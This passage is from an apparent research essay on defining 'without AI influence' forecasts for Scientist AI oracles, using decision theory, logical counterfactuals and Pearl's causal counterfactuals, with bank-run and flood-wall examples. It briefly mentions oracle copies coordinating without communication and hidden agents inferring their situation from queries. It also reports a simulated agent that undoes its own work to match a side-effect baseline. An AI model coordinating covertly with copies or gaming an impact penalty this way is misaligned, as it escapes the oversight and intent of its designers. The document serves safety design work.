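This guarantees a unique answer, but the answer may be badly wrong about the twin. In the regulator example, let w be the probability that the twin releases a forecast above one half. The correct posterior answer is 1 − w. If w is 0.3, both instances answer 0.7, and if the twin's answer is published, the regulator steps in and there is no run. If w is 0.8, both answer 0.2, the regulator does not step in and there is a run. Unless w is one half, the Predictor always gives the higher probability to the outcome that does not happen.

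Bengio and colleagues mention a prior that is certain of one particular self-consistent set of releases. With this prior, the Predictor's predictions about its twins would be correct as long as the Scaffold's releases matched that set. But someone would have to choose which self-consistent set to use, and in the regulator example there are none.

The Scaffold's own check has a related weakness, because it considers one query at a time. Take two reworded queries in the example with the average forecast, and suppose the Predictor expects the other query's answer to be 0.2. For each query the Scaffold looks for a q that satisfies

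q = 0.05 + 0.9(q + 0.2)/2

and finds about 0.255. If it releases this for both, the true chance of a run is about 0.279. Each answer has passed its check, but together they miss, because the check relied on a wrong guess about the other answer.

### What counts as one released answer

The intervention reading also needs a rule for when two answers count as the same answer. In the 2026 notation, a released answer is written Q̃ₙ(y | x), where n is the number of records in the dataset, with no time, user or machine specified. Since identical queries share one released answer, the notation cannot describe a case where the newspaper got no answer but a depositor who typed exactly the same query got one.

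Rewordings and negations of a query have their own released answers. If the system withholds its answer to "there will be a run" but still answers "there will be no run", anyone can recover the withheld probability by subtracting the released one from 1.

A version trained on a larger dataset also has its own variable, even for an identical query. But two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights share a variable name, although their answers may differ slightly.

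The guardrail doesn't fit this scheme well. It assesses the risk of releasing an answer in a deployment context c, which may include the history of earlier queries. This history grows from run to run, so the guardrail might release an answer at nine o'clock and withhold the answer to an identical query at ten. A variable with one value per query cannot represent both decisions, so one would have to include the history in x or add a label for the run.

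### Which instance is "this instance"?

A system with no memory cannot tell which instance it is, because every run of a query reads the same words, whether the newspaper or the treasurer typed them. If it is asked what would happen without "this instance's answer", it therefore cannot tell which run's answer to leave out.

This can change the answer a great deal. Return to the case where depositors give 90% of their attention to the newspaper's forecast, and let 99 small instances share the rest. If the wording of the queries tells them apart, the newspaper's answer under single removal is about 0.06 and the others' answers are about 0.11. Now suppose all 100 queries are identical, and "this answer" refers to one run. All the runs must give the same answer, q. If a run is equally likely to be any of the hundred, then on average it has one hundredth of the total influence. The answer is therefore

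q = 0.05 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.99)

or about 0.46. The newspaper's forecast still has nearly all the influence, but the system cannot use this fact without knowing which run is the newspaper's.

Adding a label to the query, such as "the newspaper will print this answer", would tell the runs apart and give the newspaper's answer its own variable in the 2026 notation. However, Bengio and colleagues recommended in 2025 leaving references to the AI out of its queries where possible, because a hidden agent could use them to work out its situation. Otherwise, they suggested stating in the query that the AI is disconnected from its environment. But "the AI" could mean one run, every run of one version, or every Scientist AI.

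### A different output from the same computation

We don't have to say which run we mean if we suppose that the computation itself is different. If the Predictor had returned a blank for this input, every instance that ran it on this input would have returned a blank too. In the example where depositors respond to the average, if the queries are identical, the answer is 0.05 whether there are two instances or a hundred.

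For exact copies, withholding the released answer by intervention gives the same 0.05, but it leaves the computation unchanged. A depositor who ran a copy of the weights at home would still get the original forecast, and so would another AI that could predict the Predictor's answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* points out that even if people ignore a model's output, they may read the predictions of other models that have anticipated it, so the hidden output can still affect them. Supposing that the computation itself was different rules out this influence too.

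However, the supposition is impossible. A fixed program with a fixed input has only one output, just as 7 × 8 has only one value. Blocking a cable or blanking a screen changes what people see, but not the program's output. If a model assigns probability 1 to the program's true output, the supposition has probability 0, so conditioning on it again gives 0/0.

The reading therefore needs its own rule for what else would have been different. If the Predictor had answered this query differently, would it also have given different answers to a rewording of the query or to a question about the bank's bond price? The definitions of probability and intervention don't settle this. Decision theorists face the same question, since their main theories of rational choice roughly match the three readings.

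| Reading | One instance's answer missing, twins still public | All twins' answers missing |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | Coherent if a random draw hides the answer; undefined if the premise says that identical computations gave different outputs | Coherent, but needs one shared draw, since separate draws soon make tampering the likeliest explanation |
| Intervention | Coherent, but the result depends on what the twins release, and there may be no self-consistent answer | Coherent, with no twin's release left to predict |
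| Changed computation | Not available, because the twins' outputs change too | Covers every twin at once, but from an impossible premise that needs a further rule |

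## Logical counterfactuals: supposing that a computation gave a different output

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and goals. To compare two acts, the agent has to work out what would happen if it did each, although it will do only one. If copies of the agent exist, it also has to decide whether they would act differently too. The newspaper has the same difficulty when it asks what would happen without its forecast while other instances run the same computation.

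### The prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, describe an agent and her psychological twin, who sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, and both know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. The agent's winnings depend on both choices:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
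| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the act with the best effects. Her choice has no effect on her twin's, so she holds the twin's choice fixed, even though she doesn't know what it is. Let p be the probability that the twin cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 1,000,000p dollars on average, and defecting is worth

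1,001,000p + 1,000(1 − p) = 1,000,000p + 1,000

Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she defects. Her twin reasons identically, and each of them leaves with $1,000.

Under evidential decision theory, she chooses the act that would be the best news. If she learned that she had cooperated, she could infer that her twin had too, and would expect $1,000,000. If she learned that she had defected, she would expect $1,000. She therefore cooperates. Even if the twin is inexact, cooperating is the better news whenever the probability m that their choices match is above 0.5005.

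Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory also recommends cooperating. The agent thinks of her decision as the output of a mathematical function that she and her twin both compute. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and she doesn't imagine one giving a different sum while the other stays the same. So when she imagines her function returning "defect", she imagines her twin defecting too, and she compares $1,000,000 if both cooperate with $1,000 if both defect.

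The evidential and functional theories disagree when a correlation has some other source. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, cancer. An evidential agent refuses to smoke, because smoking would be a sign that she has the lesion. A functional agent smokes because the lesion doesn't compute her decision, and a causal agent smokes too. Not everyone accepts this as a fair test. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that defenders of the evidential theory have argued that such cases would have to be highly unusual.

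Each theory matches one of the readings of "without this answer":

| Theory | What the agent supposes | What happens to the twin's choice | Recommendation | Matching reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Her own act is different | Stays fixed | Defect | Intervention on one release |
| Evidential | She has learned which act she took | Changes as far as her act is evidence about it | Cooperate | Conditioning |
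| Functional | The function returned a different output | Changes, because the twin computes the same function | Cooperate | Changed computation |

Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher James Joyce, observe that the decision theories agree on how to value outcomes and disagree only on which hypothetical worlds to consider. This makes the debate useful for a Predictor, which has no payoff to maximise and can leave open which choice is rational, but must still determine which hypothetical world a query describes.

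The debate continues, and much of it concerns Newcomb's problem. In this problem, an agent can take only a closed box or also take an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the closed box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted that the agent would take both. Causal decision theorists usually take both boxes because the contents are already settled. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) defends this choice and also defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

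Neal makes an exception for nearly perfect predictions, which he thinks are possible only if the predictor simulates the person's thoughts. The person then can't tell whether she is real or simulated. If she is the simulation, her choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty, so even under causal decision theory, she should take only the closed box. An instance of the Predictor is in a similar position if a rival company simulates it, because it can't tell whether it is running for the newspaper or the rival. So even under the intervention reading, "this run's answer" could be the answer from the rival's run.

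### How a program can prove that it should take five dollars

A functional agent has to know what would happen if her function returned something that it does not in fact return. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the five-and-ten problem to show how badly this can go. A program chooses between a $5 note and a $10 note and cares only about money. It has its own source code and a complete description of its simple world, and it searches for proofs of statements of the form

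"If the program takes the 5, it gets x, and if it takes the 10, it gets y."

If the program finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always takes the 5, even though one would expect no such proof to exist. To see why, let P be the statement "If the program takes the 5, it gets 5, and if it takes the 10, it gets 0."

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The program will find it and, because 5 is more than 0, will take the 5.
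2. The program then gets 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The program doesn't take the 10, so the second half of P has a false premise. In standard logic, an "if" statement with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. The program can establish this much by studying its own code.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, states that anyone who can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. A proof of P therefore exists, and the program finds it and takes the $5. Demski and Garrabrant call such a proof spurious. The program rejects the $10 because it has proved that taking the $10 would be worth nothing, and that is true only because the program rejects the $10. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because the proof contains no mistake.

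The bad choice is partly due to the program's odd design, because finding a proof triggers it. Demski and Garrabrant also consider a program that looks for the shortest proofs first and takes whichever note the proofs it finds show to be better. In this simple world it takes the $10. But if the world is harder to predict, the non-spurious proofs get longer while the spurious ones stay short, so the program can find a spurious one first.

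The Scaffold, unlike the Predictor, makes a choice when it compares releasing a forecast with withholding it. Suppose it made the comparison by looking for provable "if" statements about its own code, and the code always releases forecasts about banks. Then "If the Scaffold withholds this forecast, the bank will fail" and "If the Scaffold withholds this forecast, the bank will survive" would both be true, because the code never withholds such a forecast. If the search found the prediction of failure first, the Scaffold would release the forecast, and nobody would find out what happens when it withholds one. The 2026 design avoids this problem by using an intervention, which works whether or not the code would have withheld the forecast.

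People often suggest that no real machine can be certain of its own behaviour, because hardware sometimes fails. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with another puzzle. An agent chooses between $1 and $100, and there is a minute chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If that happens, she needs a $1,000 hospital check-up. Suppose she follows evidential decision theory and believes she almost always takes the $1. She would then treat taking the $100 as evidence that a ray had struck, which would leave her $900 out of pocket. So she takes the $1, and her belief remains accurate. As with the two instances that disagreed only after a fault or sabotage, the answer describes what happens after a malfunction.

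The agent could instead try each act occasionally, at moments she can't predict, and learn from the results. Hiding a random share of an oracle's answers works in much the same way. Demski and Garrabrant give an example where an agent learns the wrong lesson from such random trials. An applicant for a security guard job faces an interviewer who can read her source code. A single random theft might go unpunished, since the interviewer could neither predict it nor see much point in punishing it. But an applicant who routinely steals will not get the job. The random thefts therefore make a policy of stealing look much better than it is.

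Hidden forecasts could mislead in the same way. If the newspaper hides one forecast in a thousand at random, it learns how depositors respond when a forecast is unexpectedly missing. Depositors might respond differently to a system that never gave forecasts about banks, because they would have made other arrangements.

### Reasoning from an impossible premise

Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible premise a counterpossible. If a program in fact returns 0.95 for a given input, then a counterfactual that begins "If this program had returned a blank for this input" is a counterpossible.

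In David Lewis's theory, all counterpossibles are trivially true. "If A were the case, C would be the case" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. When A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so nothing can make the sentence false, and Lewis counts it as true. If the program could not have returned a blank, then "If the program had returned a blank, there would have been a run" and "If the program had returned a blank, there would have been no run" are both true.

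Schwarz finds some support for this in the way mathematicians argue. To prove that there is no largest prime, they suppose that there is one and show that a contradiction would follow. But anything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz argues that functional decision theorists who suppose things in this way must conclude that, if their theory recommended taking both boxes, the closed box would be empty, contain a million dollars, and contain a round square.

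Many philosophers reject Lewis's conclusion because some counterpossibles seem plainly false. In a well-known example from Daniel Nolan, it seems true that if Thomas Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, which is impossible, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared, and false that they would have. Nolan and others therefore add impossible worlds to Lewis's theory. An impossible world can contain a squared circle without containing every other absurdity, and whether a counterpossible is true depends on what happens in the impossible worlds closest to ours.

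That reply makes definite answers possible, but someone still has to say which impossible worlds are closest. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher William MacAskill doubts that the closest ones are those Yudkowsky and Soares want. He argues that if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, either mathematics as a whole would be radically different or every mathematical statement would be true. Either way, he says, the laws of nature would not hold, so there would be no atoms and therefore no boxes of money. Yudkowsky and Soares need a world just like ours except for one output and whatever depends on it. In the newspaper's case, the Predictor would return a blank and the bank's ledgers would still add up.

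Yudkowsky and Soares concede that no satisfactory account of such reasoning exists, and call this the main drawback of their theory compared with causal decision theory. But they regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. And a functional agent has to answer only narrow questions that people handle fairly well, such as how somebody's prediction of her act would change if her function had a different output.

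They also argue that causal decision theorists have a similar problem, because an agent in a deterministic world can perform only one physical act, yet she imagines performing others. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because even if the past and the laws of physics rule out an act, a world with a slightly different past is coherent, whereas a world with different arithmetic is not.

The example of the mathematicians is also limited, because they don't yet know that their premise is false. A Predictor partway through a calculation may be equally unsure of its own output, and can then condition on a particular output without dividing by zero. But the output, like a released forecast, is evidence about the bank, so supposing a low number amounts to supposing that the bank's accounts are healthy. The uncertainty also ends once a record of the run enters the dataset, where Bengio and colleagues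 allow executed computations as facts. Any context that contradicts that record then has probability zero.

Schwarz also objects that supposing a function gave an impossible output breaks the laws of probability. Somebody who supposes this presumably remains certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that the function did not give that output. This person is therefore certain of the premises while denying what follows from them. This is especially awkward for a Scientist AI, because its training works by removing such inconsistencies among its probabilities, and answering a query that required a logical counterfactual would introduce one.

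Schwarz would prefer a supposition that could have been true. An agent can suppose that she is the kind who cooperates, since such agents are possible. The newspaper could likewise suppose that the developers had shipped a slightly different program that returns a blank for this query.

Yudkowsky and Soares considered a related idea and objected that it doesn't change what predictors expect. Someone who has studied the old program will still predict what the old program does. To make her predictions match the new program, one has to suppose that she predicts as if the old program behaved like the new one, which brings back the impossible premise. This objection is much weaker if the supposed change comes early enough. If the developers had shipped the other program from the start, anyone who studied their program would have studied that one. However, an earlier change alters more of history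 than the one answer.

### One variable behind every copy

Causal graphs can express the functional supposition without a contradiction. Each variable is a node, and arrows run from causes to their effects. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) uses graphs with a second layer, in which each ordinary node is paired with a mechanism that determines how the node responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision rule, or policy.

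Write U for the agent's winnings, A for her act and R for her rule. For the prisoner's dilemma, where she observes nothing before choosing, the theories compute these expected values:

- Evidential: E(U | A = a)
- Causal: E(U | do(A = a))
- Functional: E(U | do(R = r))

Choosing a rule instead of an act does not by itself produce cooperation, because the twin has a rule of her own. Whether the two cooperate depends on how their rules are connected, which MacDermott and colleagues represent in two ways.

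In the physical graph, the shared source code is a common cause of both rules. Changing the agent's rule means changing how the code compiles on her machine only. The twin's rule stays the same, so defecting still pays $1,000 more. In MacDermott and colleagues' "logical-causal graph", an arrow runs from the agent's rule to the twin's. Changing her rule then means changing how the code compiles everywhere, so the twin cooperates if she does.

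A graph of this second kind for the bank would have one node for the function that turns queries into answers. Arrows would run from that node to the answer each instance computes, then to the released answers, and then to the depositors. Setting the function node to "blank for this query" would remove the answer from every instance that runs the query. This creates no contradiction, because the function is a variable with several possible values in the graph, and the graph does not include the fact that the actual program returns 0.95.

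The graph is consistent because it leaves out the fact that the actual code has only one output. It also provides no way to determine where the arrows should go. Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for their theory takes such a graph as an input, and they call working out its structure from observation and experiment perhaps the largest open problem in the field. Researchers can learn about physical causes by assigning acts to people at random and seeing what happens, but MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody knows, even in principle, how to test experimentally what would happen if a piece of code compiled differently everywhere.

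They suspect that one can usually do without this knowledge. A version of evidential decision theory that conditions on the agent's rule rather than on her observations cooperates with a twin and is probably an adequate substitute for functional decision theory. It needs only statistics about agents with different rules. For the bank, this would mean collecting data on many systems, some that answer questions about banks and some that don't. But conditioning on the rule would again pick up other differences between those systems. If developers switch off bank forecasts mainly in countries with fragile banks, withholding a forecast will appear to endanger banks.

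### When two machines run the same algorithm

Drawing the arrows requires knowing which machines compute the function. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact of the matter about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and no sign wherever ours shows a minus. If the minus sign marks negative numbers there too, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it marks positive numbers there, they compute the same function in different notation. The foreign calculator's machinery is the same either way, so whether the two compute the same function depends on how people read the display.

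The problem can extend to unrelated physical processes, since on most accounts of computation a single process runs very many algorithms at once. MacAskill suggests that some part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's function under some interpretation. If the function had returned a different output, that part of the economy would have been different too, but that difference is clearly irrelevant to her choice.

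Demski replied in a comment on MacAskill's critique that functional decision theory was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories, so some of its vagueness was deliberate. He added that the problems behind the indeterminacy also affect other theories. Evidential decision theory struggles badly with agents that are computer programs and can prove too much about their own acts, as the five-and-ten problem suggests. This is a good answer to anyone who offers the evidential theory as a safe alternative, but it doesn't provide the missing criterion. Critics still object, and *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) argues that the theory is too underspecified to give any real recommendations.

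The question is easier for exact copies of a Predictor. It is settled for practical purposes because all the copies came from one file of weights, and every user, by convention, reads the output as the probability of the statement in the query.

The foreign calculator does have a counterpart, though, in a query and its negation. If one instance answers the query and another answers its negation, it is debatable whether they run the same computation, but either answer can be worked out from the other. The safeguard is about influence, so it is more useful to ask whether readers could recover the withheld number from another answer. That question has a definite answer, which depends on what the readers know and can see.

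Asking how closely readers can recover a withheld forecast also allows for degrees of influence. Demski and Garrabrant mention the idea that an agent has full "logical control" over exact copies and less control as the resemblance weakens, but they don't know how this would work. MacAskill objects that any sharp boundary would be implausible, because a tiny physical change to a machine could then reverse what an agent ought to do. Recovering a forecast involves no such boundary. An answer that lets readers guess the forecast to within five points leaves more influence in place than one that lets them guess it only to within thirty.

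In the review, Schwarz also asks how far a changed output would spread to a function's other outputs, which is the question left open earlier about rewordings. If a Predictor that returned a blank for the newspaper's query would still return 0.95 for a rewording, then the changed-computation reading changes only the answers to identical queries, and depositors can still read the forecast in slightly different words. If the answer to the rewording would change too, someone has to specify how far the change extends, and the idea of "the same algorithm" doesn't determine that.

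### Does a Scientist AI need logical counterfactuals?

A forecast affects depositors only when someone sees or hears it. We can suppose that every screen and page that would have shown the forecast is blank. This is an ordinary physical supposition, like a power cut, and it doesn't contradict mathematics, however many screens are involved. This is the main reason to think a Scientist AI can do without logical counterfactuals.

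Demski and Garrabrant's discussion gives this view some support. They observe that the five-and-ten problem looks easy from the outside, because whoever sets the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can imagine different agents in its place. The agent has no such outside view of itself. The developers of a Scientist AI do have an outside view of it, and they have made the separation in advance by treating released answers as variables distinct from the computation.

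Safety is another reason to avoid the functional way of thinking. Hudson and Treutlein want an oracle that ignores the consequences of its own predictions, which they equate with following a "lonely" causal decision theory. Such an oracle disregards both what its answer merely reveals about similar systems (the causal part) and its influence on other agents (the lonely part). A system that considers what would follow if all its copies answered differently does nearly the opposite, and this reasoning could help the copies coordinate without communicating.

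A depositor's phone is on the list of screens because the instance behind it runs the same computation as the newspaper's instance, or one close to it. Putting it there requires only the judgement that the two machines give matching answers, which is an ordinary matter of fact. One could object that the physical supposition therefore relies on a logical idea, but nobody has to suppose that either machine gave a different answer.

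A more serious argument concerns people and machines that can work out the Predictor's answer for themselves. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues hoped that restricting the system to counterfactual queries would also limit its subtler influences on the world, and being predictable is one of these. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the predictor in Newcomb's problem as having, in effect, a twin of the agent inside her mind, and a rival AI that anticipates the Predictor's answers has a twin of the Predictor in the same sense. MacDermott and colleagues recommend that a graph show accurate predictions of an agent as depending on her rule, not on her act. In the bank's graph, an arrow then runs from the Predictor's function to the rival's forecast without passing through any released answer.

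Some invented numbers show what this does. Take the bank where the chance of a run is 0.05 + 0.9s, with s the average forecast and a withheld forecast counting as 0. Suppose depositors give 20% of their attention to a rival that publishes whatever number the Predictor computes for the newspaper's counterfactual question. Even with every released answer blocked, the correct answer q has to satisfy

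q = 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.2q

which gives about 0.061. That is close to 0.05, but the question has become circular again. Now take the bank where depositors panic once the average exceeds 0.4, and let the rival have half their attention. Both 0.05 and 0.95 are self-consistent, although the Scientist AI has released nothing at all. If the function itself had returned a blank, the rival would have had nothing to copy, and 0.05 would be the only answer for either bank.

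However, physically blanking the rival's forecast gives the same result. The functional supposition can even leave in place forecasts that a physical intervention could remove. MacAskill points out that a predictor doesn't have to run anything like the agent's algorithm, and might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. Similarly, a financial analyst may have noticed that the Scientist AI gives high forecasts whenever a bank's bonds fall, and can predict its next answer without modelling its computation. Because he relies on the system's past behaviour, his prediction would have been the same if the function had returned a blank for this one query. A physical intervention can remove his prediction too, provided that someone included him in it.

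The hardest case is a depositor who guesses what the AI is forecasting. Someone who reads about a bank's bad loans may conclude that the bank is weak and that the AI is probably telling people so. The second conclusion alone can lead her to withdraw her money, because she expects others to act on the forecast. Here there is no displayed answer to remove, so one has to specify what she would have believed instead. The natural choice is that she expects the system to give no answers about banks. This, too, is an ordinary supposition about what people believe, and a company could make it true by announcing that its system doesn't answer such questions.

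The case against logical counterfactuals therefore looks stronger. A Scientist AI needs to recognise the machines, rivals and expectations through which its answer reaches the world, which is hard, but none of these questions about the bank requires it to suppose that a program returned an output it could not return. The ordinary suppositions do have to go back months or years, because depositors form their expectations of the system, and the analyst forms his rule of thumb, from answers it released that long ago.

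## Earlier versions, whose effects are already in the record

Suppose five years ago an earlier version of a Scientist AI forecast floods in a riverside city, and the council built a wall in response. The city now asks the present version how likely a flood is next year "without AI influence". The present version has released nothing yet, but AI has already influenced the answer through the wall.

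The earlier version may also still be in use. If the county's flood office never upgraded, people there will keep reading its forecasts whatever the present version does. The earlier version's old answers are evidence of what the present version will answer, since both start from the same prior and share much of their data.

In the 2026 design, a later dataset contains the earlier one, so an ideal Bayesian posterior for the later dataset is the earlier posterior updated on the new records. The earlier answer to a query therefore equals the average of the possible later answers, weighted by how likely they seemed at the time. Suppose a wet spring has a 40% chance and would lead to a later answer of 0.6, while a dry spring would lead to 0.1. The earlier answer is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3. Someone who finds the old forecast, and knows nothing about the newer records, therefore already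 has a good guess at the new forecast even if the present version withholds it.

### Where the present version's past ends

The n in Q̃ₙ(y | x) identifies a version by the number of records it was trained on. Suppose the earlier version was trained on 1,000 records and the present one on 1,500. In the 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues allow only causal models in which a version's released answers cannot cause its own training records. The earlier version's flood forecast therefore cannot have caused any of the first 1,000 records, but it may have caused any of the next 500, which may include the council's minutes and the builders' invoices. The present version's answers cannot have caused any of the 1,500.

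For each version, the design then divides all variables into past and future. The past contains the training records and everything that could have helped cause one of them under some causal model, except the version's own released answers. Everything else is in the future. The earlier version's flood forecast was in the future for that version, but is in the past for the present version, along with the wall.

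This matters because of the rule that an intervention on a released answer, meaning an answer from the version in question, may change estimates about the future but never about the past. Silencing the present version therefore leaves every effect of earlier versions in place. Even the most sweeping supposition in the 2026 paper, in which the system gives noprediction for every query, silences only one version, so the wall and any houses that people have built behind it remain.

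A predecessor still in use also keeps answering when a newer version gives no answer. Its network doesn't change, so it returns the same numbers as before, though more people may now read them. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* repeats the warning that people may turn to a second oracle when the first gives no answer, and they already know how to use an old version.

Predecessors cause less trouble than twins in one respect, because a predecessor's answer may already be in the dataset, where the present version can take it as given. The calculation was circular for twins because a twin's answer is the same number that the present version is computing.

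But a series of versions can reach the self-consistent answer one step at a time. Suppose that, in the example of the bank where the chance of a run is 0.05 + 0.9s, depositors rely on the previous version's last forecast when the newest version is silent. The first version has no predecessor and answers 0.05, and each later version takes its predecessor's forecast into account. Their answers rise toward 0.5 in the same sequence as those of the oracles that each suppose they don't exist. Those oracles go through the sequence in a single calculation, whereas the versions take years and the public sees every step. Each version correctly predicts what would happen without its own forecast.

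### Taking the wall away

Some invented numbers show how much depends on what happens to the wall. Suppose a flood-prone river rises above its old banks in 20% of years, and a calm one in 2%. Five years ago this river was equally likely to be either, so the earlier version forecast an 11% chance of flooding each year. The council built a wall that holds back nine in ten high waters. Since then the river has risen above its old banks once, in the third year, and the wall held.

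Those five years of readings raise the probability that the river is flood-prone to about 0.82, and the chance of high water next year to about 0.167. If "without AI influence" means the present version withholds its forecast, the wall stays and the chance of a flood is about 0.017.

The city might instead want to know what would happen if no version had ever influenced it. Adding "the earlier version released no forecast" to the context does not answer this. If the dataset records the release, the premise contradicts the dataset and the probability is undefined. If the dataset lacks that record, the premise is possible, but the dataset still records the wall. The Predictor would then assign high probability to something else having persuaded the council to build it.

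Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, illustrates the mistake with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". We judge the first sentence by holding fixed that Kennedy died and looking for another killer. We judge the second by rerunning history with Oswald not shooting, leaving open whether Kennedy dies. The city's question is of the second kind, but conditioning answers the first kind.

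Heitzig points out that conditioning and intervening give the same result when somebody hands a predictor a hypothetical report from outside. They differ when the predictor also models the process that produced the report. A predecessor's forecast is a historical event, and many of its causes and consequences are in the dataset.

Pearl's method for rerunning history has three steps:

1. **Abduction.** Use everything observed to infer the background facts. In the city, this gives the 0.82 probability that the river is flood-prone, and the high water in the third year.
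2. **Action.** Change the model so that the supposition holds, and leave the rest alone. Here, the earlier version's forecast becomes a blank.
3. **Prediction.** Run the changed model forward from the background facts found in the first step.

The third step requires a judgement about the council. Suppose it would have built the wall anyway with probability 0.25, on the advice of its own engineers. If it had not, the high water of the third year would have flooded the city. That high water is a background fact, so it stays in the rerun. Suppose the council would then have built a wall with probability 0.6. The chance that there would be no wall today is 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.3, and the chance of a flood next year is

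0.3 × 0.167 + 0.7 × 0.017 = 0.062

Removing only the wall from today's city would give 0.167, which is nearly three times as high because it leaves out what the council would have learned from a flood.

An ordinary intervention skips the first step. *Sufficient Causes* (Pearl, 2019) shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a fire needs both oxygen and a struck match, and a separate fair coin decides whether each is present. Striking a match by intervention then causes a fire half the time. But if we know there is no fire, the chance that striking a match would have caused one is only a third, because the lack of fire is evidence that oxygen is missing. If a single coin decides both, the chance is zero.

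A Scientist AI has the components that Pearl's method needs for this calculation. In the 2026 design, each causal model consists of functions that determine effects from causes and noise variables for whatever is left to chance. But the design requires the Predictor to handle interventions only on the present version's answers, and it forbids those interventions from changing estimates about the past. Blanking a predecessor's forecast has to change such estimates, since the purpose is to find out whether the wall would exist without it. The developers would need to add a separate kind of query for this.

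### Why older changes give less certain answers

The 0.062 depends heavily on what the council would have done after a flood that never happened. The answer rises to about 0.11 if the chance that it would have built a wall is 0.2 instead of 0.6, and falls to about 0.03 if the chance is 0.9. The Predictor would have to predict fewer such decisions for a forecast released last year, but for one released twenty years ago it would also have to predict who would have won the local elections and where people would have bought houses.

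Physical systems can cause the same difficulty without any human decisions. In *When Counterfactual Reasoning Fails*, Aalaila, Großmann and colleagues (2025) applied Pearl's three steps to simulated systems, where they could calculate the true counterfactual and compare. They inferred the hidden noise from imperfect observations, changed the starting point slightly, and recomputed what followed. In the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos, they changed one coordinate by 0.0001. Even with the correct parameters, the recomputed path diverged from the true one after about 500 time steps. It diverged after about 300 steps with estimated parameters, and after about 10 with parameters drawn from the range consistent with the data. In a model of logistic growth, which is not chaotic, the paths stayed close.

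The same methods had reconstructed the actual history well. So a Predictor that accurately explains the city's last five years could still be wrong about what those years would have been like without the forecast. But the result is less worrying for questions about probabilities than for questions about exact paths, because a small disturbance might change the date of a storm without much changing how often the river floods. In the city's case, the council is probably a larger source of error than the weather.

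We also cannot check the answer, because we cannot rerun the city's last five years. Pearl observes that we likewise cannot treat the same patient twice, once with a drug and once without. If the present version withholds its forecasts over many years and in many cities, people can compare its withheld estimates with how often floods occur, but no future flood record can show whether 0.062 was right.

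### Which version of the question to ask

| What one supposes | Chance of a flood next year | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| The present version withholds its forecast | 0.017 | Should the system release this forecast? |
| The wall disappears today and nothing else changes | 0.167 | How much protection does the wall give now? |
| The earlier version never released its forecast | 0.062 | How much have the system's forecasts changed the city's risk? |

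Researchers who study the side effects of AI agents have faced a similar choice. A common method penalises an agent for changing the world too much compared with a baseline. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares several baselines. One is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start, which resembles a world where no version ever gave a forecast. Another is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action, which resembles silencing only the present version.

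The baseline that goes back to the start can lead an agent to undo its own work. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' simulated environments, an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls off the end and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. The agent takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back so that it breaks. *Low impact agency* (2023) describes the general problem as an agent that tries to reverse its past actions, however much harm that does.

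Similarly, if the Scaffold chose forecasts by how close they would bring the city to a world without any AI, it could favor forecasts that would persuade the council to demolish the flood wall. Bengio and colleagues' guardrail avoids this because it compares releasing an answer with withholding it, and the wall is there in both cases.

A baseline that starts from the present can miss delayed harm. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt, where it later breaks. By then the broken vase is part of the baseline, so the agent receives no penalty. They correct this by assessing the action at the moment the agent takes it, comparing the future with the action to the future without it.

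In the city, people may have built houses behind the wall because they felt safe there, and a flood that overtops it would now do more damage. The earlier version's guardrail should have accounted for this before the release. If it underestimated the danger, the present version's guardrail won't detect the mistake, because the houses are there whether or not the present version answers. An audit can attribute that damage to the system only by asking what would have happened without the earlier forecast, so the question is worth asking even though the answer is uncertain.

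An auditor also has to decide what would have replaced the earlier forecast, which could be a blank or something else. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) mentions a baseline, proposed by Kosoy in 2021, in which an agent always delegates to a human. For the city, the replacement would be whatever its engineers would have predicted. This baseline is more useful than a blank to a council deciding whether the AI is worth paying for, because the council would probably not have planned its flood defences without a forecast.

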